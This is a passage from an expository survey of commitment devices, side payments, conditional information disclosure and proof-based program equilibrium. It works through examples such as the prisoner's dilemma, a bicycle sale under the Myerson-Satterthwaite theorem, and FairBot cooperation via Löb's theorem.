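Another way to eliminate bad equilibria is to require a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their commitments together. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both programmers would gain by switching to programs that cooperate. Because the group can include all the players, every strong equilibrium is efficient if the players have commitments available that would produce any improvement they agree on. However, a game may have no strong equilibrium.

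Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, works out which outcomes survive in a large class of public goods games. In these games each player would rather contribute less and have the others contribute more, as in the base game if cooperation counts as a contribution. Each player submits a function $c_i$ that gives the most they will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. The function may never fall when the others contribute more. A profile of contributions $a$ is acceptable if

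$$a_i \le c_i(a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

and the mechanism selects the largest acceptable profile.

These commitments can be circular because they depend on what the other players do, but Heitzig's rules settle such cases. If both programmers submit "I will do whatever you do", the mechanism selects mutual cooperation, the larger of the two acceptable outcomes. A promise to do the opposite of the other player is inadmissible, because the promised contribution falls as the other player contributes more.

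He illustrates the mechanism with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where seven governments agreed on a package of concessions after long preparation. He argues that eight commitments would have produced the same package. For example, France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, Germany would raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs, and Britain would cut tariffs if Japan raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus. Japan's growth promise depended on Canada's, Canada's depended on American concessions, and one of those concessions depended on the tariff cuts by France and Britain. The conditions are circular, and under the mechanism every government acts.

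Under ordinary Nash equilibrium, Heitzig finds the usual result that many outcomes are possible. An outcome can arise if and only if every player gets at least what they would get without the mechanism, so mutual defection is still possible. The strong Nash outcomes are exactly those in the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by changing what they contribute, while everyone else contributes only what they would have contributed anyway. In the base game without lotteries, (C,C) is the only outcome in the core, because player 1 would leave (C,D), player 2 would leave (D,C), and both would leave (D,D) together.

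The gains can be large. In Heitzig's simplest example, each player's payoff is the total contribution minus half the square of their own contribution. With ten players, each contributes 1 unit if they act alone, and their payoffs add up to 95. The largest possible sum is 500, reached when each contributes 10.

The core may be empty, though, and then there is no strong equilibrium. Heitzig proves that it is non-empty for some kinds of payoffs, including certain combinations of separate benefits and costs. The core may also exclude the outcome with the highest welfare. In his climate example, three countries have different costs of cutting emissions and different benefits from the total cut, and the cuts that maximise total welfare lie outside the core. Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still sustain these cuts, but his theorem implies otherwise with the parameters he gives.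 The first country would get 0 from them, compared with 5.5 if all three acted alone, so it would refuse even if no other country did.

Players also need a way to find a strong equilibrium. Heitzig shows that they can reach the core without talking to each other. Starting from no commitments, each player in turn picks the best outcome that the others' current functions allow, then offers to contribute as much as possible without ending up with less than that outcome would give them. After everyone has done this once, the result is in the core. He notes that such modesty is not very realistic, because a player who moves early could often have obtained more by offering less.

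In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, a discussion paper marked very preliminary, Oechssler (2026) studies what happens when players use a similar mechanism repeatedly. In each period, every player makes two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much". The mechanism picks an outcome that satisfies at least one statement from each player, or the default outcome if no such outcome exists. It then resets everyone's statements to match that outcome.

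In the base game, the programmers might start from mutual defection. Each can restate defection in one statement and add "I will cooperate if you do" in a second. A player loses nothing by adding the second statement if the other player ignores it. Once both have made it, the mechanism may select mutual cooperation. If either player then withdraws their commitment, both return to defection. Oechssler needs two statements so that a player can protect the current outcome with one and propose an improvement with the other.

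Oechssler proves that the process ends in Pareto efficient outcomes in a broad class of dilemmas, even if players know nothing about each other's preferences. The theorem assumes that players adapt in a particular way. They never make a statement that could make feasible a new outcome worse for them than the previous period's, and they treat the reset statements as a forecast of what the others will do next. Oechssler calls the second assumption crucial. If the players use the mechanism only once, the bad equilibrium remains. He also doesn't use the sum of payoffs, because he doesn't want to compare utility between people. A simpler version of the mechanism had a small practical trial in a fundraiser for Ukraine, which raised more than €60,000. People promised to donate a given number of euros if at least that many people made the same promise.

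### Payments and the largest sum

Efficiency alone can leave the programmers at (C,C), where their payoffs add up to 6. To reach the sum of 10 at (D,C), player 1 has to pay player 2 for cooperating while he defects. Suppose he commits to paying her $t$ if that happens:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: D | $10-t$, $t$ | 1, 1 |

If player 1 defects, player 2 prefers to cooperate when $t$ is more than 1. If she cooperates, he prefers to defect when $t$ is less than 7. When $t$ is between 1 and 7, defection remains dominant for him and cooperation is her best reply, so (D,C) is the only Nash equilibrium. When $t$ is exactly 1, (D,C) is also an equilibrium, but player 2 is indifferent.

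If only player 1 can promise payments, every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the sum of 10. Player 2 can always secure 1 by defecting, which leaves at most 9 for player 1. By promising her slightly more than 1, player 1 can guarantee himself an amount as close to 9 as he likes, so no equilibrium gives him less than 9. Every equilibrium therefore gives him 9 and her 1.

When both players can promise payments, they may use them against each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate a result that Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie published in 2005 with a game between two drivers:

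| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: swerve | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The payoffs have the largest sum, 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 can do better for himself by committing to pay 20 to player 2 if that happens. He would then lose 19 if he swerved and she went straight, so going straight is now dominant for him. She swerves, he gets 2, and the sum falls to 2. He never has to pay the 20 because he doesn't swerve.

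Jackson and Wilkie let all the players make such promises simultaneously, with no limit on the amounts. According to Geffner and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie found games that have efficient outcomes but in which every equilibrium with payments is inefficient. Payments can therefore reduce welfare even when the promises are voluntary and everyone knows all the payoffs.

Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to make players build up their promises in small steps. In each round, a player can promise to pay another player or burn at most a small amount $\delta$ for each outcome, so no player can drastically change the game in a single move. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to continue. As soon as anyone votes to stop, the players choose their actions, and the promises made so far remain in force.

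In one example, two players get nothing if both choose A, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 an additional 1 if they both choose B. After the six rounds, (B,B) gives him 4 and her 3. If either departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both play A. Because promises are capped at 1 per round, no single round of promises can make it worthwhile to leave A when the other player chooses it, so the threat to play A remains credible throughout.

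The general theorem applies to any Nash equilibrium of the original game that meets a technical stability condition, which Geffner and colleagues say the vast majority of equilibria satisfy. If a division of the largest possible sum gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces that division. In the base game, mutual defection is such a Nash equilibrium, so the programmers could share the 10 equally or divide it in any other way that gives each more than 1.

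But bad equilibria remain. If each programmer expects the other to stop after the first round, neither gains by voting to continue, and small promises are not enough to prevent mutual defection. Geffner and colleagues argue that players are unlikely to settle for this when better equilibria are available, but acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule it out.

If the players can only burn money, they can still reach any outcome that all of them strictly prefer to the original equilibrium. Player 1 could gradually commit to burning 7 if he defects while player 2 cooperates, which reduces his payoff in that case from 10 to 3, and player 2 could commit to burning 1 in the reverse case. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium, and neither would have to burn anything. But their payoffs would sum to 6, because without transfers player 2 has no reason to accept (D,C).

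The players can make every equilibrium reach the largest sum by putting all the payments in a single contract that takes effect only if both sign it. Suppose player 1 proposes that he defect, that player 2 cooperate, and that he pay her $t$, with a heavy fine for anyone who does something else. If she refuses, both defect and get 1. She accepts any payment above 1, so in every subgame-perfect equilibrium he gets 9 and she gets 1. If she proposes instead, the payoffs are reversed, so the sum is still 10 and the proposer still gets the whole gain from the contract.

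Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved a result of this kind for Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next. If the players can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and observe the game fully, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the sum of payoffs.

| Result | Solution concept | Who enforces | What they must know | What it delivers |
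|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong | every subgame-perfect equilibrium, if generic | planner with a severe penalty | players know the game; planner knows a bound on the number of outcomes | Pareto efficiency |
| Arieli and colleagues, two players | every subgame-perfect equilibrium, if generic | mediator | players know the game; mediator knows the order of moves | Pareto efficiency |
| Heitzig | every strong Nash equilibrium, if one exists | central body or each player's own laws | players know the payoffs; the mechanism doesn't need them | Pareto efficiency |
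| Oechssler | long-run result of adaptive play | each player's own laws | players know their own preferences and the default | Pareto efficiency |
| Geffner and colleagues | some subgame-perfect equilibrium | whoever enforces the payments | players know the payoffs and see all promises | largest sum |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | every subgame-perfect equilibrium | whoever enforces the contract | players observe the situation and all actions | largest sum |

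### What a contract cannot observe

A contract can reward cooperation only if its enforcer can tell whether the players cooperated. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a contract has to treat different circumstances alike. In the paper's example, two firms use AI agents to develop software together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but it can't make the agent work hard if nobody can verify effort.

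Huang and colleagues divide the possible states of the world into cells, each containing states that the contract can't tell apart. They then assume a positive probability of states in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium under the contract. Even the best equilibrium therefore loses welfare on average, which is quick to show because the assumption already excludes the best outcome in those states. The harder question is how often real contracts satisfy the assumption. They argue that this happens often, because many relevant facts are unpredictable or too expensive to verify.

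Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, which requires full observation and a rich set of contracts. Huang and colleagues say their own result fails if a contract can distinguish every relevant state or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

Huang and colleagues also tested five language models on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player chose both a visible action and a hidden level of effort. The models negotiated contracts, which a separate coding agent turned into enforceable programs. On a welfare scale where 100 is the best possible result, models told to maximise their own payoff averaged 38.9, while models told to maximise the group's total averaged 99.9. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second group's near-perfect score is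 not very informative by itself, since those models were told to pursue the total that the scale measures. Comparing the two versions is more informative. Among models maximising their own payoff, enforced contracts came close to the best result when they covered everything that mattered, but fell far short when the models could secretly withhold effort.

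## Private information and conditional disclosure

With a signed contract for side payments, the two programmers always reach the largest sum, 10, because both know what player 1 gets when he defects and player 2 cooperates. Suppose instead that this payoff is 10 if his backlog is heavy and 7 if it is light, and only he knows which. Player 2 names the payment she wants for cooperating while he defects, and he accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both defect and get 1. He would pay almost 9 with a heavy backlog, but less than 6 with a light one. If she thinks the chance of a heavy backlog is above 5/8, she does better to demand almost 9 and risk a refusal. If the backlog is light, he then refuses, and their payoffs add up to 2 instead of 7.

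Letting player 1 make the offer would solve this problem. He would offer slightly more than 1, whatever his backlog, and she would accept. When both players have private information, there may be no procedure that works.

### A sale with secrets on both sides

Economists call a player's private information their type. All players know how likely each type is, but each player knows only their own type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as possible on average, given what the others do. An outcome is ex post efficient if it would still be Pareto efficient once everyone knew all the types.

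Manea and Maskin (2022), in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, give a small example of a sale, which works as follows if the good is a bicycle and the values are in dollars. The seller values the bicycle at either $50 or $300, and the buyer values it at either $100 or $400. The four combinations are equally likely. A sale changes the sum of their payoffs by the difference between the two values:

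| | Seller's value is $50 | Seller's value is $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is $100 | +$50 | −$200 |
| Buyer's value is $400 | +$350 | +$100 |

Efficiency requires a sale in every case except the top right one. Suppose both report their values to a broker, who arranges a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher and sets the price halfway between the two reports. A $400 buyer who reports honestly pays $225 or $350, depending on the seller, and gains $112.50 on average. If he claims to value the bicycle at only $100, he loses the sale half the time but otherwise pays $75, so his average gain rises to $162.50. Similarly, the $50 seller gains $100 on average if she reports honestly and $150 if she claims a value of $300. If both lie, the broker arranges no sale, even though a sale between these two would produce the largest total gain.

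No other pricing rule solves the problem. The $100 buyer should get the bicycle half the time, so he will pay at most $50 on average. If the $400 buyer pretended to be the $100 buyer, he would get $200 of value on average and pay at most $50, for a gain of at least $150. To keep him from doing so, the rule can charge him at most $250 for getting the bicycle with certainty. The buyer's average payment is therefore at most $150.

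The $300 seller should sell half the time, so she needs at least $150 on average. The $50 seller could imitate her, receive the same $150 and give up the bicycle only half the time, gaining at least $125. She will therefore be honest only if she receives at least $175 for a certain sale. Averaged over the two types, the seller must receive at least $162.50, which is $12.50 more than the buyer will pay.

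A rule is incentive compatible if nobody expects to gain by claiming to be another type while the others are honest. It is interim individually rational if every player, knowing their own type but not the others', expects to do at least as well as by walking away. Under the best rule that satisfies both conditions, some mutually beneficial sales don't happen. When the buyer's value is $100 and the seller's is $50, a sale happens only 80% of the time, which makes it less attractive for a $400 buyer to pose as a $100 buyer. The average gain from trade falls from $125 to $122.50.

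Manea and Maskin point out that if the bicycle became worthless to the $50 seller but kept its value for everyone else, she would have less reason to pretend that she was reluctant to sell. Efficient trade would then be possible, and total welfare would be higher even though the bicycle had lost its value to her.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this failure is general. They consider one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. The two traders' values are independent, and each has positive probability density throughout an interval. Both traders care only about their average gain in money. If the two intervals overlap, no incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism is ex post efficient unless an outsider subsidises it. The overlap means that nobody can be sure in advance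 that a sale would be worthwhile. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes this condition as uncertain gains from trade. If the buyer's value were certain to be higher than the seller's, a fixed price between the two intervals would always produce an efficient sale.

The theorem covers every form of bargaining, including haggling, deadlines and sealed offers, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both traders for their values in confidence and then make the moves they would have made themselves. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained in the original game by behaving as if they had the other value, so the traders' original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

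Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the cumulative distributions of the seller's and buyer's values, $b_1$ the seller's highest value and $a_2$ the buyer's lowest. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1} \bigl(1 - F_2(t)\bigr)\,F_1(t)\,dt.$$

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, equal to the entire average gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller asks for more than her value unless her value is high, and the buyer offers less than his unless his is low. They complete 9/16 of the worthwhile sales but obtain 27/32 of the possible gains, because the sales they miss are the least valuable.

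Efficient trade is sometimes possible when the traders' values come in discrete steps. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller who values an object at 1 or 4 and a buyer who values it at 0 or 3. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" is then efficient, and neither trader has any reason to lie. The bicycle example shows that discrete values don't always permit efficiency. Manea and Maskin also cite work showing that efficient trade can become possible if the traders share ownership of the object at the start.

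The timing of the contract also matters. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown that honest and efficient mechanisms need no subsidy if some types can end up worse off than they would be without the mechanism. In the bicycle example, the buyer and seller could sign a contract before learning their values. It could charge the buyer an average of $62.50 if his value turns out to be $100 and $262.50 if it turns out to be $400. Honesty is still optimal, the seller still gets her $162.50, and when they sign, each expects to gain $62.50. But a buyer who already knows that his value is $100 expects to lose $12.50 and will refuse to sign.

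### Commitments that cannot check a type

Conditional commitments don't remove this obstacle by themselves. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) studies players who choose commitment devices after learning their own type but not anyone else's. She proves that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. With full information, the corresponding theorem of Kalai and colleagues required only feasibility and individual rationality.

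To state the extra condition, let $t$ be the combination of everyone's types and $\mu(t)$ the agreed outcome for that combination. For every player $j$ of type $t_j$, and every other type $s_j$ that this player could claim to be,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j(t, \mu(t_j, t_{-j})) \mid t_j\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j(t, \mu(s_j, t_{-j})) \mid t_j\bigr].$$

The condition is necessary because a device's response can depend on the other player's device but not on that player's type. Suppose the $300 seller submits a device that accepts only a high price. The buyer's device can respond to it, but the $50 seller can submit the same one. If she would gain by doing so, the original plan was not an equilibrium. Some worthwhile sales can therefore fail to happen even when the buyer and seller can read each other's commitments perfectly.

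### Disclosing only to those who disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, drop the incentive compatibility condition by letting players prove their types. Disclosure must be verifiable, so a player can prove their true type or stay silent but can't prove a false one. The decision to disclose can depend on the other players' devices, just as the choice of action can. Each player submits a device that works like this:

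```
for each other player:
    disclose my type to them only if they use the agreed device
if all the others use the agreed device:
    play my part of the agreed outcome
else:
    play my part of the punishment
```

If everyone submits this device, everyone learns all the types, and they can carry out the agreed outcome. If player $j$ submits anything else, the others still disclose to each other, which lets them coordinate the punishment, but they tell $j$ nothing. Let $\tau_{-j}(t_{-j})$ be the punishment, which may depend on the punishers' own types. It deters every type of player $j$ if

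$$\max_{a_j}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j\bigl(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))\bigr) \mid t_j\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j(t, \mu(t)) \mid t_j\bigr],$$

which is what interim individual rationality means in a general game. The left side is an average over the others' types because $j$ has to choose an action without knowing them. If the punishers disclosed their types to $j$ as well, $j$ could tailor the action to them and might escape most of the harm.

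DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a payoff is possible in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. They add that any efficient payoff is attainable, but this is true only if the payoff is also individually rational. A finite game always has at least one such payoff, because one can start from any equilibrium without commitments and, for each combination of types, switch to an efficient outcome that nobody likes less. Every type then expects at least as much as before. Like the other folk theorems, this one permits bad equilibria, including one in which the bicycle is never sold.

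With these devices, the buyer and seller can use the halfway price again. The $400 buyer would still rather pay the price meant for the $100 buyer, but he can't prove that his value is $100. If he withholds proof of his value, there is no sale.

### When unconditional disclosure fails

In the bicycle example, verifiable disclosure would often be enough without any conditions. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 wants to prove it because doing so lowers the price. The seller can therefore infer that a silent buyer values it at $400. Likewise, the buyer can infer that a silent seller values it at $50. Economists call this unraveling. It can fail if disclosure is costly, if nobody knows whether a silent player had any proof to offer, or if the proof would also reveal something else that the other side could exploit.

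DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the last problem with two countries in a dispute over territory. They use symbols, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each country 10. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 60 from a war if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 thinks the army is strong with probability 0.25. If it offers 60, either type accepts and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, only a weak country 2 accepts, so country 1 keeps 80 with probability 0.75 and otherwise expects 20 from war, for an average of 65. Country 1 therefore offers 20 and goes to war whenever country 2 is strong.

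A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places in its defences is weak. In a surprise attack on the weak place, country 1 gains 5 and country 2 loses 10, while country 1 loses 8 if it attacks the other place. Without an inspection, country 1 doesn't make a surprise attack because it would lose 1.5 on average by guessing the place. After an inspection, it would offer 60 and then attack the weak place anyway, leaving country 2 with 50. A strong country 2 expects more than that from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

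Forges's commitments can't secure peace here either. If the countries never fight, both types of country 2 must receive the same share on average, because otherwise one type would imitate the other. A strong country 2 can get at least 55 by fighting, even if country 1 attacks one of the two places at random. Country 1 can get 50 on average by fighting. Peace would therefore have to give the two countries at least 105 in total, but there is only 100 to divide.

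Conditional disclosure makes peace possible. Country 2 commits to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 62 if country 2's army is strong and 22 if it is weak. Both types of country 2 then get 2 more than before, and country 1's average rises from 65 to 68. If country 1 submits any other commitment, country 2 refuses the inspection and fights, and country 1 still doesn't know where the weak point is.

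Disclosure would not have to be conditional if the inspectors could examine the army without finding the weak point. A strong country 2 would invite them in, so a refusal would reveal weakness. In a workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that separating the two kinds of information may be especially hard for AI systems. A system that has to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network to prove one fact may expose others that a rival can exploit.

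The workshop version also includes an auction in which conditional disclosure raises welfare even though an efficient outcome is available without it. Two firms bid for a prize worth between 0 and 1 to each, with every value equally likely, and both pay their bids but only one wins. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its value, each bids half the square of that value, and their payoffs add up to 1/3 on average. If both commit to bidding nothing and the winner is chosen by coin toss, the average sum is 1/2. The coin toss is efficient and gives neither firm a reason to lie, but the prize often goes to the firm that values it less. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value can bid a tiny amount and the other nothing, which brings the average sum close to 2/3. This requires disclosure because, without proof, each firm would claim to have the higher value.

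### A program that approximates the device

The device in the theorem recognises only exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that assesses other programs by their behaviour, building on Oesterheld's earlier work on programs that simulate each other. This program checks that the others would disclose in return and play their part before it discloses anything, then checks that they have disclosed and would still cooperate before it plays the agreed action.

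To keep the programs from waiting on each other forever, all the programs at each level of checking share a random draw. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the draw makes copies of the program skip the usual checks together and cooperate, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. If everyone submits this program, the agreed outcome always occurs.

A deviator can exploit the moments when the others skip their checks. If $\bar u$ is the largest payoff any player can get in the base game, the most a deviator can gain is

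$$\delta = \bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2} - 1\right).$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1%, this is about 2% of $\bar u$, so the result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might still gain a little by switching. The program also has to cut some simulations short, so it will occasionally punish a program that would have cooperated.

Sharing the program creates a problem that doesn't arise with full information. If a player's type is written in the code, anyone who reads the code to check the commitment also learns the type, so disclosure can no longer be conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private facts in a separate module, or having copies of the players inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. They describe their framework as an idealised standard and say that neither today's institutions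 nor today's AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities it needs.

### Paying for advice after the facts come out

Sometimes a fact can be verified only after the decision that depends on it. A shopkeeper, for example, may recommend an appliance despite knowing that it is defective. A promise to refund the customer if it breaks makes the recommendation more believable. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) analyses such promises in a game where a sender learns the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Before the state is drawn, both players can commit to paying each other, or to burning money, depending on the state and the action. A court or other enforcer verifies the state after the receiver acts.

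Neither player has private information when they commit, so the payments can't give away a secret. The order in which they commit still makes a large difference to welfare, which Geffner counts after any burning:

| Who commits first | Welfare in the worst equilibrium | Is there always an equilibrium with maximal welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | can be lower than without commitments | yes |
| Sender | equals that of the best fixed action | no |
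| Both at once | can be lower than without commitments | no |

Geffner shows how commitments can reduce welfare with a game that has two equally likely states. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State L | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| State R | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without commitments, the sender wants action 0 in both states, so the receiver learns nothing from the message. Action 0 gives the receiver 2 on average and action 1 gives 1, so the receiver always picks action 0. Welfare is 6, the highest possible.

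Now suppose both commit at once. The sender promises to burn 5, and the receiver 12, if the receiver takes action 0 in state R. The sender now prefers action 1 in state R and reports the state honestly, and the receiver follows the advice. Nobody burns anything, but welfare drops to 5 despite the better communication, because action 1 is the worse choice for the pair in state R. The sender gets 2 on average and would prefer the old outcome. But if the sender withdraws its promise, the receiver ignores the message and avoids action 0 because of the 12 it might have to burn, which leaves the sender with 0. If the receiver commits first, the same game has an even worse equilibrium, with a welfare of 2.

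When the sender commits first, welfare in this game can't fall below 6, but in other games this order rules out the best outcome. In another of Geffner's examples, the players always disagree about which of two actions is better. The sender gains 3 from one and the receiver gains 2 from the other, and the actions swap roles between two equally likely states. Maximal welfare is 3, which requires always taking the sender's preferred action. If the sender commits first or both commit at once, no equilibrium does better than 2.5, the expected welfare from either fixed action, because each player can secure too much by declining to pay. If the receiver commits first, it can promise to burn large sums after outcomes the pair wants to avoid, and some equilibrium reaches 3.

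Finding the best promise can also be difficult. Geffner proves that when only the sender can commit, choosing the best payment scheme is NP-hard even with two actions, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The sender has to decide in which states to give up the action it prefers. Each concession lowers the sender's payoff but makes its advice more credible, and the sender wants to lose as little as possible while still getting the receiver to follow the advice. This resembles packing a knapsack with indivisible items. If the sender can commit to a lottery over payment schemes and privately see which one is drawn, it can make a fraction of a concession, and a fast algorithm finds the optimum. If only the receiver can commit, the problem is easy with two actions, because the receiver can decide state by state whether a different recommendation is worth paying for.

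### Facts that players cannot prove

Conditional disclosure protects players who can prove a fact but fear what others will do with it. An inspector can count tanks and an auditor can check a firm's costs, but it is much less clear how a buyer could prove that a bicycle is worth no more than $100 to him. Geffner's payments don't help either, because they require someone to verify the state eventually. If nobody can ever check the buyer's value, the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite found still apply, however well the traders can read each other's commitments.

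The players also need to understand each other's devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that, unless their developers have coordinated, AI systems from different developers may be unable to confirm that it is safe to disclose information to each other's devices. A device also can't disclose a fact that its owner doesn't know, such as the result of a calculation that nobody has done yet.

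## What it takes to read another player's commitment

A player can publish a program's full code and still leave the other player unsure what it will do. The code determines the program's behaviour, but the other player has to work that behaviour out, and no method works for every program.

Suppose somebody claims to have written a checker that takes any two programs and always reports correctly whether the first will cooperate with the second. Player 2 could then submit this:

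```
run the checker on me and the other program
if it reports that I cooperate:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Whatever the checker reports about this program is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Alan Turing used the same idea in 1936 to prove that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

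Tennenholtz allows only programs that always halt, so an outsider can predict what any of them will do by running it. But players can't build such a predictor into their own programs, because if one allowed program could predict all the others, someone could write another that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of the prediction.

A useful checker may still exist if it is allowed to return no answer sometimes. Nobody can exploit a player who defects whenever the answer is missing, though he will miss some chances to cooperate.

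### From matching text to predicting behaviour

The matching program avoids the problem because comparing two texts always takes a finite number of steps. But it defects against a copy of itself that has an added comment. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds that a version written in C++ would defect against one written in Python.

Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

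Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach* that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same way either. A player therefore cannot always apply the rule of cooperating with any program that behaves the same way as its own, however that program is written. Filan raised a further difficulty. Suppose one program cooperates if the texts match and otherwise defects, and another defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. They look like two wordings of the same rule, but each cooperates only with its own wording, so they behave differently and even a perfect test of sameness would tell them apart.

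Van der Hoek and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the other program will cooperate with mine. To keep this question answerable, they replace general programs with finite decision trees. Each branch has a condition on the players' actions, including future ones, so "I cooperate if she does" is a permitted strategy. They call an outcome coherent if the conditions in every player's tree justify every action that player takes.

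This brings back the circular promises that Kalai and colleagues avoided, so some combinations of strategies have several coherent outcomes and others have none. Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. Without that condition, deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do this quickly in every large case.

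### Cooperating only after finding a proof

A program can also demand a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate:

```
go through every proof of at most k symbols
if one of them proves that the other program cooperates with me:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Critch calls this program FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs are written in a formal system that can describe programs by coding them as numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

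The limit $k$ guarantees that the search ends. If the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who defects against DupocBot in the base game therefore gets a payoff of 1. The language and layout of the other program don't matter, as long as a short enough proof of its cooperation exists.

It is harder to see that, if $k$ is large enough, DupocBot cooperates with its own copy. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is programmed to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect. Critch writes that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

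The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\vdash P$ for "the system proves $P$", and let $\Box P$ be the statement, inside the system, that $P$ has a proof. Then

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Let $P$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The code alone is enough to prove $\Box P \to P$, because if $P$ has a proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore has a proof, so both searches find it and both programs cooperate.

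The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let $L$ be the sentence "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$".

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $L$ has one. Combining this with $L$ itself gives a proof of $P$.
2. If $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true, by assumption. So if $L$ has a proof, $P$ is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is $L$. The system has therefore proved $L$.
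4. Since $L$ has a proof, $P$ follows from step 2.

This argument puts no limit on the length of a proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied this kind of cooperation between idealised programs that no computer could run. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Each step now uses up some of the allowed length, because it takes symbols to write down $k$, name the programs and check other proofs. But writing $k$ in binary takes only about $\log_2 k$ digits, or 20 for a limit of one million. The length of the whole proof grows much more slowly than $k$, so the proof fits within the limit once $k$ is large enough.

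His result also covers pairs of different programs. If each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, then both cooperate, as long as their limits on proof length are large enough. He lets each program search through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

### How large the search must be

The limit $k$ has to exceed the length of the shortest proof that the two copies cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every $k$ above some threshold is sufficient, but they don't compute the threshold. A proof in their system is at least as long as the statement it proves, which gives a modest lower bound on $k$.

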